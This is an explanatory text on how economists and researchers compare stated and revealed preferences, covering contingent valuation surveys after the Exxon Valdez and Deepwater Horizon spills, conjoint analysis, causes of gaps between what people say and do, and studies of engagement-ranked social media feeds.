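Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must refer to mental states when they describe the options, but argues that the objection from beliefs shows only this. Once economists have described the options as the chooser sees them, they can still treat a preference as a pattern in the chooser's behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to a separate worry, that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. She argues that a theory can explain by unifying many facts, without naming a cause for each.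 Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that the recent defences fail.

Thoma's position seems coherent, but accepting it means giving up on inferring preferences from behaviour alone. Her disagreement with Hausman then makes little difference to someone collecting evidence. Thoma could describe the woman with the nut allergy as choosing cake that she takes to be plain, while Hausman would say that she wanted plain cake and had a false belief about this one. Under either description, the person collecting evidence has to find out what she thought was in the cake.

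## Asking people what they would pay or choose

Some things people value never show up in their choices. A family in Ohio may care whether a bay in Alaska stays clean, although they will never go there or buy anything because of it. Economists call this passive use value and usually measure it by contingent valuation, a survey that describes a change, such as a plan to prevent oil spills, and asks whether people would pay a given sum for it. Researchers use the answers to estimate willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) reports that thousands of these surveys have been carried out in more than 130 countries.

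### Building the survey

1. Describe the problem and a plan that would deal with it, including what the plan would not do. Test the description on small groups until people without a high school degree can follow it and find the plan believable.
2. Choose a means of payment that nobody could avoid if the plan went ahead, usually a tax or a utility bill.
3. Give each respondent one price, drawn at random from a handful, and ask for a vote for or against the plan at that price.
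4. Give respondents a reason to believe that the answer counts, for instance by telling them truthfully that the government will consider the results.
5. Ask afterwards why they voted as they did, whether they believed the description, and whether they want to change their vote.

The second, third and fourth steps are meant to give respondents a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a respondent thinks the survey might influence the government, and knows that she would have to pay if the plan went ahead. She can then do no better than vote yes if she would rather have the plan at the stated price than go without it, and no otherwise. Carson and the economist Theodore Groves showed in 2007 that the incentives under these conditions are the same as in a binding referendum. An open question, such as "What is the most you would pay?", doesn't give the same reason to be honest, because a respondent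 can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it.

The argument applies to deliberate misreporting but not to misunderstanding. A respondent who thinks her answer is one among thousands also has only a weak reason to be careful, and she may prefer to please the interviewer.

The viewer from the first section says she would pay 5 dollars a month for a limit on her viewing, but she has not answered a question of this kind, because nobody could make her pay. Carson points out that anyone who might want a new product has a reason to say yes so that a company will offer it, since they can decide later whether to buy.

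### From votes to dollars

A yes at 50 dollars implies that a person would pay at least 50, and a no implies that she would pay less. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents vote yes at 10 dollars, 40 per cent at 50 and 20 per cent at 100. Then 30 per cent would pay at least 10 but less than 50, so a cautious analyst counts them at 10. Another 20 per cent would pay at least 50 but less than 100 and count at 50. The last 20 per cent count at 100, and those who refused to pay 10 count at zero. Mean willingness to pay is therefore at least

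0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 33 dollars.

The top fifth of respondents account for 20 of the 33 dollars, so the result is sensitive to the highest price in the survey. If the analyst had also tried 200 dollars and 10 per cent had voted yes, the lower bound would have risen to 43. The median, the sum that half of the respondents would pay, avoids this problem. Here it is between 10 and 50 dollars, however much the richest or keenest respondents would pay. But the total that all households would pay depends on the mean, so multiplying the median by the number of households doesn't give that total.

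The calculation uses a conservative assumption about values that fall between the prices offered, but it also assumes that every vote is accurate. If people vote yes to sums they would not really pay, the "lower bound" can be too high.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that the state paid for as it prepared to sue. The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2 per cent.

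Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and the plan. They used maps and photographs, and said the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. Just before the vote, interviewers read out reasons for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money.

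The plan won 67 per cent of votes at 10 dollars, 52 per cent at 30, 51 per cent at 60 and 34 per cent at 120. Each respondent then voted again, at a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. When theory did not settle a design question, Carson and colleagues chose the option likely to produce a lower estimate. They therefore showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no.

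Using both votes, the team estimated a lower-bound mean of 53.60 dollars per household. Fewer than 9 per cent of respondents would have paid more than 250 dollars, but they account for about 22 dollars of that mean. The median was about 30 dollars. The total loss calculated from such a survey depends on which statistic is used. The team multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households and reported a loss of 2.8 billion dollars. The lower-bound mean would have given 4.87 billion, and the mean of a curve fitted to the same votes 7.19 billion.

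The follow-up questions showed that a no vote did not always mean indifference. Before being asked why they voted as they did, 18 per cent of respondents objected that Exxon or the oil companies should pay. About a third doubted that the escort ships would prevent a great deal of the damage. Adjusting statistically for the first group raised the median from 30 to 37 dollars, and adjusting for the second instead raised it to 42. Some people also imagined a bigger or smaller spill than the survey described, and correcting for that alone lowered the median to 27. With all three adjustments it was 48 dollars. These people had answered a somewhat different question from the survey's, and without the follow-ups their votes would have looked like ordinary valuations.

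A second national survey two years later gave almost identical estimates. This is good evidence that people did not answer at random, but it does not rule out a bias that affected both surveys equally.

Exxon settled for 1 billion dollars in damages and also spent more than 2 billion on response and restoration. Carson cites an estimate of only 4 million dollars for the recreation days lost in the Sound, so almost all of the measured loss fell on people whose behaviour the spill had not changed.

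### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

If answers measure the value of what a plan achieves, people should normally be willing to pay more for a plan that achieves more. Economists call this sensitivity to scope. The best-known failure comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), the second edition of a study that Exxon copyrighted in 1992. Visitors to a shopping mall filled in questionnaires about migratory birds that were dying in oil-filled ponds. One group considered a plan to save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, people were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000.

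Critics concluded that respondents were paying for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which does not depend on the number of birds. Carson instead points to the questionnaires, which also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A respondent who cared about the population's survival could reasonably have treated all three as minor losses. When the economist Michael Hanemann later repeated the study in the same mall setting with losses of 1 and 10 per cent, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

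Carson's explanation works for someone who cares about populations, but not for someone who cares about each bird, since saving 200,000 birds spares a hundred times as many from dying in oil as saving 2,000. The result is therefore compatible with both warm glow and concern for populations. Asking respondents why they voted as they did would have helped distinguish the two.

### The 1993 panel

At a conference, Exxon presented research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. In response, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that writes the rules for assessing oil-spill damage, appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found the bird result hard to reconcile with consistent choice, but they rejected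 the view that these surveys contain no useful information. They concluded that a good survey could give a court a starting point for deciding damages.

The panel asked for a random sample, interviews in person or possibly by telephone, and a yes-or-no vote on a tax. Interviewers should remind people of comparable places that the accident left unharmed, and of other things they could do with the money. When a design choice is unclear, the researchers should take the option that lowers the estimate. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, and would call its findings unreliable if it had any of these defects:

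- many people refused to take part or to answer the valuation question
- answers responded too little to the size of the damage
- respondents did not understand the task
- respondents did not believe that the damaged area would fully recover, where the survey said it would
- respondents did not explain their votes by the plan's cost or value

The second item doesn't specify how much more people should offer for a larger plan. A test can show that they offer more, but economic theory rarely predicts the size of the increase, because a person may care less about each additional bird once a plan has saved many.

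Some of the panel's other advice has turned out to matter less, such as its recommendation that surveys offer an explicit option not to vote. Kopp, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, found that adding this option changed neither the votes nor the estimates if analysts counted those who chose it as voting against.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, economists and survey researchers working for the government bodies responsible for the Gulf of Mexico's natural resources applied the method on a larger scale. They spent more than three years developing the survey. From October 2013 to July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face. Before each visit, the household received a letter from the Department of Commerce, NOAA's parent department, saying that the study was important for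 policy.

Respondents voted on whether to pay a one-time tax of between 15 and 435 dollars for a programme to prevent a similar spill. Half of them, chosen at random, heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Share voting for the programme | 15 dollars | 65 dollars | 135 dollars | 265 dollars | 435 dollars |
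|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level it was higher for the larger set of injuries. The lower-bound mean per household was 136 dollars for the smaller set and 153 for the larger. Multiplying 153 by about 112.6 million households gives the headline figure of 17.2 billion dollars. BP's 2016 settlement included 8.8 billion dollars for damage to natural resources, but the reasoning behind that amount is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

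The survey passed its scope test, but the difference was small. It was 17 dollars, or about 12 per cent more money for a considerably longer list of injuries, and a little under twice its standard error. Respondents may have cared mostly about marshes and birds, or voted mainly on oil spills in general.

The votes at 435 dollars, the highest tax, are a larger worry. The lower-bound calculation, applied to the bottom row of the table, gives about 152 dollars, and about 122 dollars of that comes from the 28 per cent who voted yes at that price. If 10 per cent of respondents voted yes at 435 dollars only to express approval, and would really have paid nothing, the estimate would be 43.50 dollars too high. The response rate was also only 48 per cent, though the team sent a shorter paper questionnaire to homes that had not taken part, and about half of them returned it.

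### Does it matter that no money changes hands?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually do. The NOAA panel expected surveys to overstate what people would pay. It cited an experiment in which people were more willing to contribute to maintaining the water flow in two Montana rivers when the contribution was hypothetical than when they had to pay cash immediately. Those who agreed to give offered similar amounts in both cases, so most of the gap came from people who said they would contribute but would not have paid anything.

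Carson reports a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues, in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. A few very high ratios pulled the mean well above that. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 77 studies of consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average, and by more for expensive products.

Carson doubts that these comparisons are much evidence about a good contingent valuation survey, since the experimenters often tell one group repeatedly that its answers will have no effect. Where people's behaviour also reveals how much they value something, survey figures are fairly close to the behavioural ones. Carson and his co-authors collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies, for example between what people said a fishing site was worth and what they spent travelling to it. On average, the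 survey figure was 0.89 times the behavioural one. But Carson notes that published ratios cluster either close to one or far above it, which suggests that researchers publish the results they expect. None of these comparisons could cover pure passive use value, because it leaves no behaviour to compare with the survey answers.

One remedy researchers have tried is a cheap-talk script, in which they tell respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them to answer as if the money were real. In experiments that Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor published in 1999, a long script removed the gap between hypothetical and real votes. In 2001, John List tried a script in sports-card auctions, where it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. A script can also make people overcorrect, because they learn from it which way to change their answers.

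The other remedy is to ask those who voted yes how sure they are, and count only the confident ones. Patricia Champ and colleagues used this method in 1997 with donations to remove roads near the Grand Canyon. When they counted only people who gave the highest score on a ten-point scale, the hypothetical donations came close to the real ones. An analyst can choose the cut-off that reproduces real payments where there are any, but for passive use value there are none, so she has to borrow a cut-off from a study of something else. The Exxon Valdez survey used a milder version, inviting people who favoured the plan only weakly to change their vote.

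### Hausman against Carson

Jerry Hausman's *Contingent Valuation* (2012), published in the same journal issue as Carson's paper, reached the opposite conclusion. (This Hausman is an economist, not the philosopher Daniel Hausman of the previous section.) An OECD summary lists his three main complaints as hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. He thinks respondents often have no stable preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He argues that until these problems are solved, the surveys "should have zero weight in public decision-making."

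Carson responds to the scope complaint with evidence that surveys can avoid insensitivity to scope. In a 1997 review he found 30 tests in which separate groups valued smaller and larger goods and gave the larger good a higher value. In two large surveys, on pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and on a conservation area in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. He concedes that surveys still tend to fail such tests when the good is a small reduction in risk, or when one programme protects several species and the analyst wants a separate value for each. He also cites a meta-analysis that found the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept to be of similar size in surveys and in real transactions.

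A stricter test checks whether separate values add up. Suppose one group values a pair of lakes together, a second group values the first lake alone, and a third values the second lake assuming it has already paid for the first. The two separate values should add up to the value of the pair. Diamond and Hausman's earlier article, *Contingent Valuation*, claimed that no survey had passed such a test. Carson answers that people fail it with ordinary goods too, and cites an experiment in which students failed it with coffee and pizza. This is a fair defence of surveys in comparison with markets, but a weaker defence of the dollar figures. If people's values for pizza depend on how it is bundled with other goods, a survey's figure for a lake may depend on bundling as well.

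Both men already had a part in the dispute. Carson had led the economic side of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez, and Hausman had edited the volume of research from Exxon's conference. They did not settle it. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but claimed only that the debate was still open. One of them, John Whitehead, was still exchanging papers with other critics in 2024.

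The evidence counts against Hausman's strongest claim, because people who made up their answers on the spot would not produce votes for the plan that fall as its price rises, repeat two years later and vary with what respondents believed about the plan. But someone with a steady, general concern for the environment and no particular sum in mind could produce all of these patterns. Such a survey is therefore safer evidence of whether people care about something, and whether they care more about one thing than another, than of the exact number of dollars they would pay. The NOAA panel noted a similar pattern in market research, where surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

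### Choosing between bundles of features

In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, respondents only compare options. A respondent sees two options side by side, each described by several features, and says which she would choose. A computer sets each feature at random, and she usually repeats the task with several new pairs. Political scientists use the same design with candidates or immigrants instead of products.

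Suppose renters choose between pairs of invented flats that vary in rent, commuting time and whether there is a balcony. They choose flats with a balcony 56 per cent of the time and flats without one 44 per cent of the time. Because a computer assigned the balconies at random, the two groups of flats are alike on average in every other way, so the 12-point difference is the effect of the balcony. This is called an average marginal component effect, and it measures how much changing one feature alters the probability that people choose an option, averaged over all respondents and all combinations of the other features in the design.

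Because of the second average, the result depends on the survey's design. If rents in the survey range from 900 to 1,000 dollars, a balcony will often decide the choice. If they range from 500 to 2,000, rent will decide most choices and a balcony will have a smaller effect, even though people like balconies just as much. An analyst should therefore make the mix of options resemble the one people actually face, and not compare effects from surveys with different mixes.

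A feature's coefficient in the fitted logit formula is the amount by which it changes utility. Dividing one coefficient by another gives the rate at which people trade one feature for the other, as with the tea and the queue in the previous section. If an extra minute of commuting lowers the utility of a flat five times as much as an extra dollar of monthly rent, a minute is worth 5 dollars a month. This assumes that every minute counts the same, which is doubtful if the commutes in the survey range from 5 minutes to 90. Any hypothetical bias about money also distorts the result. If people give rent less weight in a survey than they would when signing a lease, the coefficient on rent is too small and every dollar value is too high. In their meta-analysis, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods of this kind overstated willingness to pay by more than direct questions did.

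### A check against Swiss votes

Researchers can seldom compare a conjoint survey with real decisions about the same features. They could in Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide by secret ballot which foreign residents would become citizens. Voters received an official leaflet describing each applicant, which for most voters was probably their main information about the person. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto could therefore estimate how origin, education and other features on the leaflets had affected the votes. In 2015 they published a comparison of these estimates with the results of surveys in which Swiss citizens judged invented applicants who varied in the same features.

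The surveys recovered the effects in the referendums well, and estimates from the best design, which showed two applicants side by side, were within 2 percentage points on average. This is impressive, since people might hide their prejudices on this subject. But the comparison tested only how well the surveys measured the importance of each feature, and a survey can get that right while misjudging how many applicants voters would accept. The real decision was also unusually like a survey, since voters read a short list of facts about a stranger and paid nothing. The result is weaker evidence that surveys can predict decisions such as renting a flat, where people visit, hesitate and spend their own money.

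### What an average effect says about the majority

Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik objected in 2022 that an average effect can favour one option when most people prefer another. Suppose 60 of 100 renters prefer the ground floor but care more about a short commute, so they consider the floor only when the commutes are equal. The other 40 insist on an upper floor whatever the commute. Every flat in the survey has a short or long commute and is on the ground or an upper floor, and the four combinations are equally likely.

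When only one flat in a pair is on the ground floor, the 40 always choose the upper flat. The 60 choose the ground-floor flat when the commutes are equal, which happens in half of these pairs. In the other half they choose the flat with the shorter commute, which is the ground-floor flat half the time, so they choose the ground floor in 75 per cent of the pairs. Overall, renters choose the ground-floor flat 0.6 × 75 = 45 per cent of the time. The average effect of being on the ground floor is negative, although most renters prefer it, because floor decides all of the minority's choices in these pairs but only half of the majority's.

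Kirk Bansak, Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Yamamoto accept that the measure mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, and argue that it should do so for elections. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a feature that voters like only slightly will rarely win a candidate a vote. The average effect reflects this because it equals the change in vote share that a candidate can expect from having the feature.

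Both sides are right, but about different questions. A landlord who wants to know which flats will attract tenants should use the average effect, since tenants would reject the ground-floor flats in the example more often than they would choose them. The average effect would give the wrong answer to a housing committee that wants to know which floor most tenants would prefer, other things being equal. The committee should instead show each tenant pairs of flats that differ only in the floor.

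## Finding out why answers and choices differ

The viewer from the first section says she wants to watch videos for 30 minutes an evening, but she watches for 90. She may have given a low figure because 90 minutes sounds bad. She may not realise how long she watches, or she may know and find it hard to stop. She may have been thinking of weekdays, while the log includes Sundays. Or she may be happy to watch less, but keep watching because her friends will be talking about the videos tomorrow. These explanations call for different responses to the same two figures. We should doubt the 30 if she was embarrassed, or the 90 if she can't stop. If she was thinking of weekdays, both may be correct.

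### Six causes and their tests

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look good | Answers lean towards the respectable option, and more so when someone is listening | Vary how private the answer is |
| Weak self-insight | She mispredicts her own choices, even in private | Reward accurate predictions and compare them with what she does |
| Impulse | Choices she makes in advance are closer to her answers than choices she makes on the spot | Let her choose for next week, then let her choose again when the time comes |
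| Difficulty finding words | She recognises a good description of her preferences but can't write one | Offer her several descriptions to pick from |
| Mismatched measures | The gap shrinks once the question and the choice cover the same options, period and price | Rewrite the question to match the choice |
| Being trapped by what others do | She would stay if others stayed, but would rather that everyone left | Ask separately what leaving alone and leaving together are worth to her |

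Different causes can produce the same gap, so one test is often not enough. A viewer who can't resist the next video and a viewer who misjudges her own habits may both plan to watch for 30 minutes and stop after 90. An analyst can tell them apart by asking them beforehand to predict how long they will watch, with a prize for accuracy that is too small to affect how long they do. The first viewer knows her weakness and predicts 90 minutes, although she would prefer 30, while the second predicts 30.

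Several causes can also operate at once. If the viewer says 40 minutes instead of 30 when she answers anonymously, embarrassment explains 10 minutes of the gap, and something else must explain the other 50.

### Checking the question and the audience

Mismatched measures are worth ruling out early because the check often requires only the questionnaire and the log. The log may count 20 minutes of video that played while the viewer was cooking. Or the question may have asked about a typical evening, while the log covers a week she spent ill in bed. Hypothetical bias, discussed in the previous section, can arise similarly when the question leaves out a price that the real choice includes.

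To test whether people change their answers to look good, researchers can ask some of them face to face and others anonymously. A list experiment gives even more privacy. Suppose half of a sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other half sees the same four plus "I watched videos past midnight last week". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40 per cent of people watched past midnight. If only 25 per cent admit it when asked directly, some of the others are hiding it. The method gives a figure for the group but can't show whether a particular person watched.

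Asking people to choose for someone else is a less certain remedy. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the pressure to look good, the researchers asked them to build a news feed for an invented person. These feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But an interviewer was still present, and people may pick worthier reading for a stranger than they want for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who had none.

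### When people can't put a preference into words

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people could describe their preferences well enough for an AI system to act on them. In the study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote instructions, with their choices still available to them, for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. Afterward, they made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's 13 earlier choices, and another received only the participant's instructions. Bonuses depended partly on what the agents picked, so participants had a reason to write carefully.

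The agent given the participant's earlier choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of her new ones, and the agent given her instructions predicted 71 per cent. An agent that knew nothing about her predicted 65 per cent. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to catch inconsistencies. Two choices from easy pairs gave only 68 per cent, presumably because most people make the same choice when one lottery is clearly better.

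Ellis and Huang then had Claude write the instructions, using the same 13 choices and the same directions that the participant had received. An agent following Claude's instructions predicted 73 per cent of the new choices, a result statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore contain nearly all the useful information, and the participants' own instructions left some of it out. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude's had more about expected value, the average payout of a lottery. How well the instructions were written also mattered, since those written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than the participants' own, but GPT-5.4 predicted 74 per cent of the new choices when it followed Claude's.

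This is good evidence that people struggled to write useful instructions, but it doesn't fully show why. Someone may leave out a rule because she can't phrase it or because she has never noticed that she follows it. Showing her several descriptions and asking which one matches how she chooses would help to distinguish the two.

The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices are hard to summarise. Suppose someone takes 30 dollars for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 40 dollars, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of 40 dollars to a 25 per cent chance of 30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, which should not change their preference under the standard economic theory of risk. Among participants who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Among those who showed the most, the advantage of the agent with the choices was about six points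 larger. Someone who also treats certainty as special has more to explain than someone with a single attitude to risk, who can describe it in a sentence.

The comparison favours choices in one respect, because the researchers scored both agents against later choices. If a woman writes "don't let me gamble on long shots" and then gambles on one, the agent that obeyed her counts as wrong. This matters little for small lotteries but would matter a great deal for how the viewer spends evenings. Claude's instructions have the same problem, since they summarise past choices and would repeat any bad habits.

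Participants were also poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. When a participant's written instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent with access to both sources followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it ran on Claude, but 49 per cent if it ran on GPT-5.4. Anyone who builds such an agent is therefore also deciding, perhaps without knowing it, how much weight it gives a person's instructions relative to her choices.

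### Impulse, and films that gather dust

The clearest evidence of impulse comes from comparing a choice someone makes in advance with one they make on the spot. In 2009 Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman published a study of customers who rented DVDs by post from an Australian company. The customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented one of the first kind before one of the second.

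Nobody asked these customers any questions, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer and badly worded questions can't explain the pattern. Weak self-insight still might, since a customer may order a documentary because she wrongly expects to be in the mood for it on Friday. The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests some of them were learning what they would feel like watching. The later section on commitment devices covers present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes immediately.

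### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

The first section gave a numerical example of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The general result follows from a short derivation. After each video, the far-sighted self ("system 2") still wants another with probability *q*. A wanted video is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. The impulsive self ("system 1") moves straight on to the next video with probability *p*.

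System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Once it has had enough, the user watches one more video with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on. These add up to *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and her expected net gain, *S*, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

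Substituting the first equation into the second gives

S = v/(1 − q) − W × T

The term *v*/(1 − *q*) is the total value of the videos she wants. If the platform makes its videos more gripping but no better, this term stays the same while *T* grows, so each extra video reduces her gain by *W*. If the platform makes her want more videos, by raising *q*, each extra video adds *v* − *W* to her gain. Visits get longer in both cases, so their length alone doesn't show which change took place.

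In the earlier example she wanted 10 videos worth 2 each, and *W* was 1, so her gain is 20 minus the number of videos she watches. Her gain reaches zero when her visits average 20 videos, and if they average more than that, she stops coming. So if the platform can change only how gripping its videos are, it maximises her viewing time by choosing the setting that leaves her with no benefit.

Gripping videos may also be more enjoyable. If the average value of a wanted video rises steadily from 2 when no videos are gripping to 2.4 when all of them are, her gain is 10 with no gripping videos and 11 when half are gripping, but only 4.6 at 90 per cent and zero at about 93 per cent. Her visits keep getting longer as the share of gripping videos rises, so a platform that treated every increase in viewing time as good would go far past the point where she gains most. It would miss the early improvement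 if it instead treated every increase as harmful.

In the model, system 2 decides whether to start a visit, while system 1 can prolong one. So if visits get longer while people open the app less often, more gripping content is a likelier explanation than better content. This is only a rough test, because people also open apps on impulse.

### What users of Twitter and X said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. The questions were the same for both sets, so they did not indicate which set a tweet came from.

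 The order was random.

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent.

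Difficulty finding words probably doesn't explain the political result, since users only had to answer yes, no or indifferent about a tweet in front of them. Impulse could explain it, because an angry tweet can provoke a reply from someone who would rather not have seen it. But users may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights, and the audit didn't vary how private their answers were.

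Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing those by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained. Following people's stated wishes made the feed more pleasant at the risk of creating an echo chamber. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed satisfied users' stated wishes just as well, with far less divisive content and without the echo chamber. This is a small trial of what a platform could do, because there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and the algorithm had picked half of them.

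*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feed with people's broader values. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. The users ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, through a questionnaire, and a language model identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers measured how well the users' order of values matched the order in their feeds, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

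Posts from accounts that people followed agreed moderately with their values (0.30). The values that the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15). This second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm most strongly boosted posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability.

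Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain much of this. The posts that people liked and reposted agreed with their values, but the posts they replied to agreed much less, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, at −0.07. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post she dislikes may therefore see more posts like it.

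The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. The researchers call for a causal test. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, an article about the study, overstates the result by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite. However, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had been bringing people more provocative posts. He added that X had since changed the weighting to favour replies to friends, which had greatly reduced the problem. The 2024 results may therefore not describe the current feed.

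Part of the gap could also arise because ranking values is different from ranking posts. Someone who puts caring first may still want to read about border security. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspects many people care about seeing a diverse set of content, which is not one of the 19 values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no relationship between the order of posts in engagement-ranked feeds and their order when ranked by users' chosen values. To learn which order users prefer, researchers would have to let them use both for a while.

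### Staying because everyone else stays

A person can use a product she wishes did not exist even if she knows what she wants, says so honestly and resists every impulse. Suppose a student would demand 50 dollars to leave a platform for a month while her classmates stayed, because she would miss their jokes and invitations. She would also pay 20 dollars for everyone, including her, to leave together. Both her daily use and her complaints about the platform then accurately reflect her preferences. An analyst who asked only what she would demand to leave by herself would record a benefit of 50 dollars, although the student would be better off if everyone left.

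Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this in college students' use of TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform does to people who don't use it, the estimated benefit turned negative. They call this a trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

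The comparison separates a trap from the other causes fairly well. Impulse or weak self-insight might distort the payment a student would accept to leave TikTok, but neither explains why her valuation should change sign when her classmates leave too. Concern for others might explain it, because a student who thinks TikTok is bad for her classmates could pay to get them off it even if she felt no pressure to use it herself. It would therefore help to ask what she expects to miss. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers limit their finding to the college students in the experiment. Students share friends, parties and gossip to an unusual degree, and someone who watches videos alone may feel much less pressure to use TikTok because others do.

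## Checking whether people like what they want

The viewer from the first section rates the last half hour of her evening 3 out of 10, but she keeps watching and does the same the next evening. She may stay because her friends are there, as students stay on TikTok because of their classmates. Or the videos may attract her more than they please her. Wanting is the motivational pull towards something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. The two usually rise and fall together, so how hard someone pursues a thing is normally a fair guide to how much she enjoys it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge claim that separate brain systems produce wanting and liking, so one can grow without the other. If they are right, the viewing log mainly records wanting, and an analyst interested in liking has to measure it separately.

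### Dopamine without pleasure

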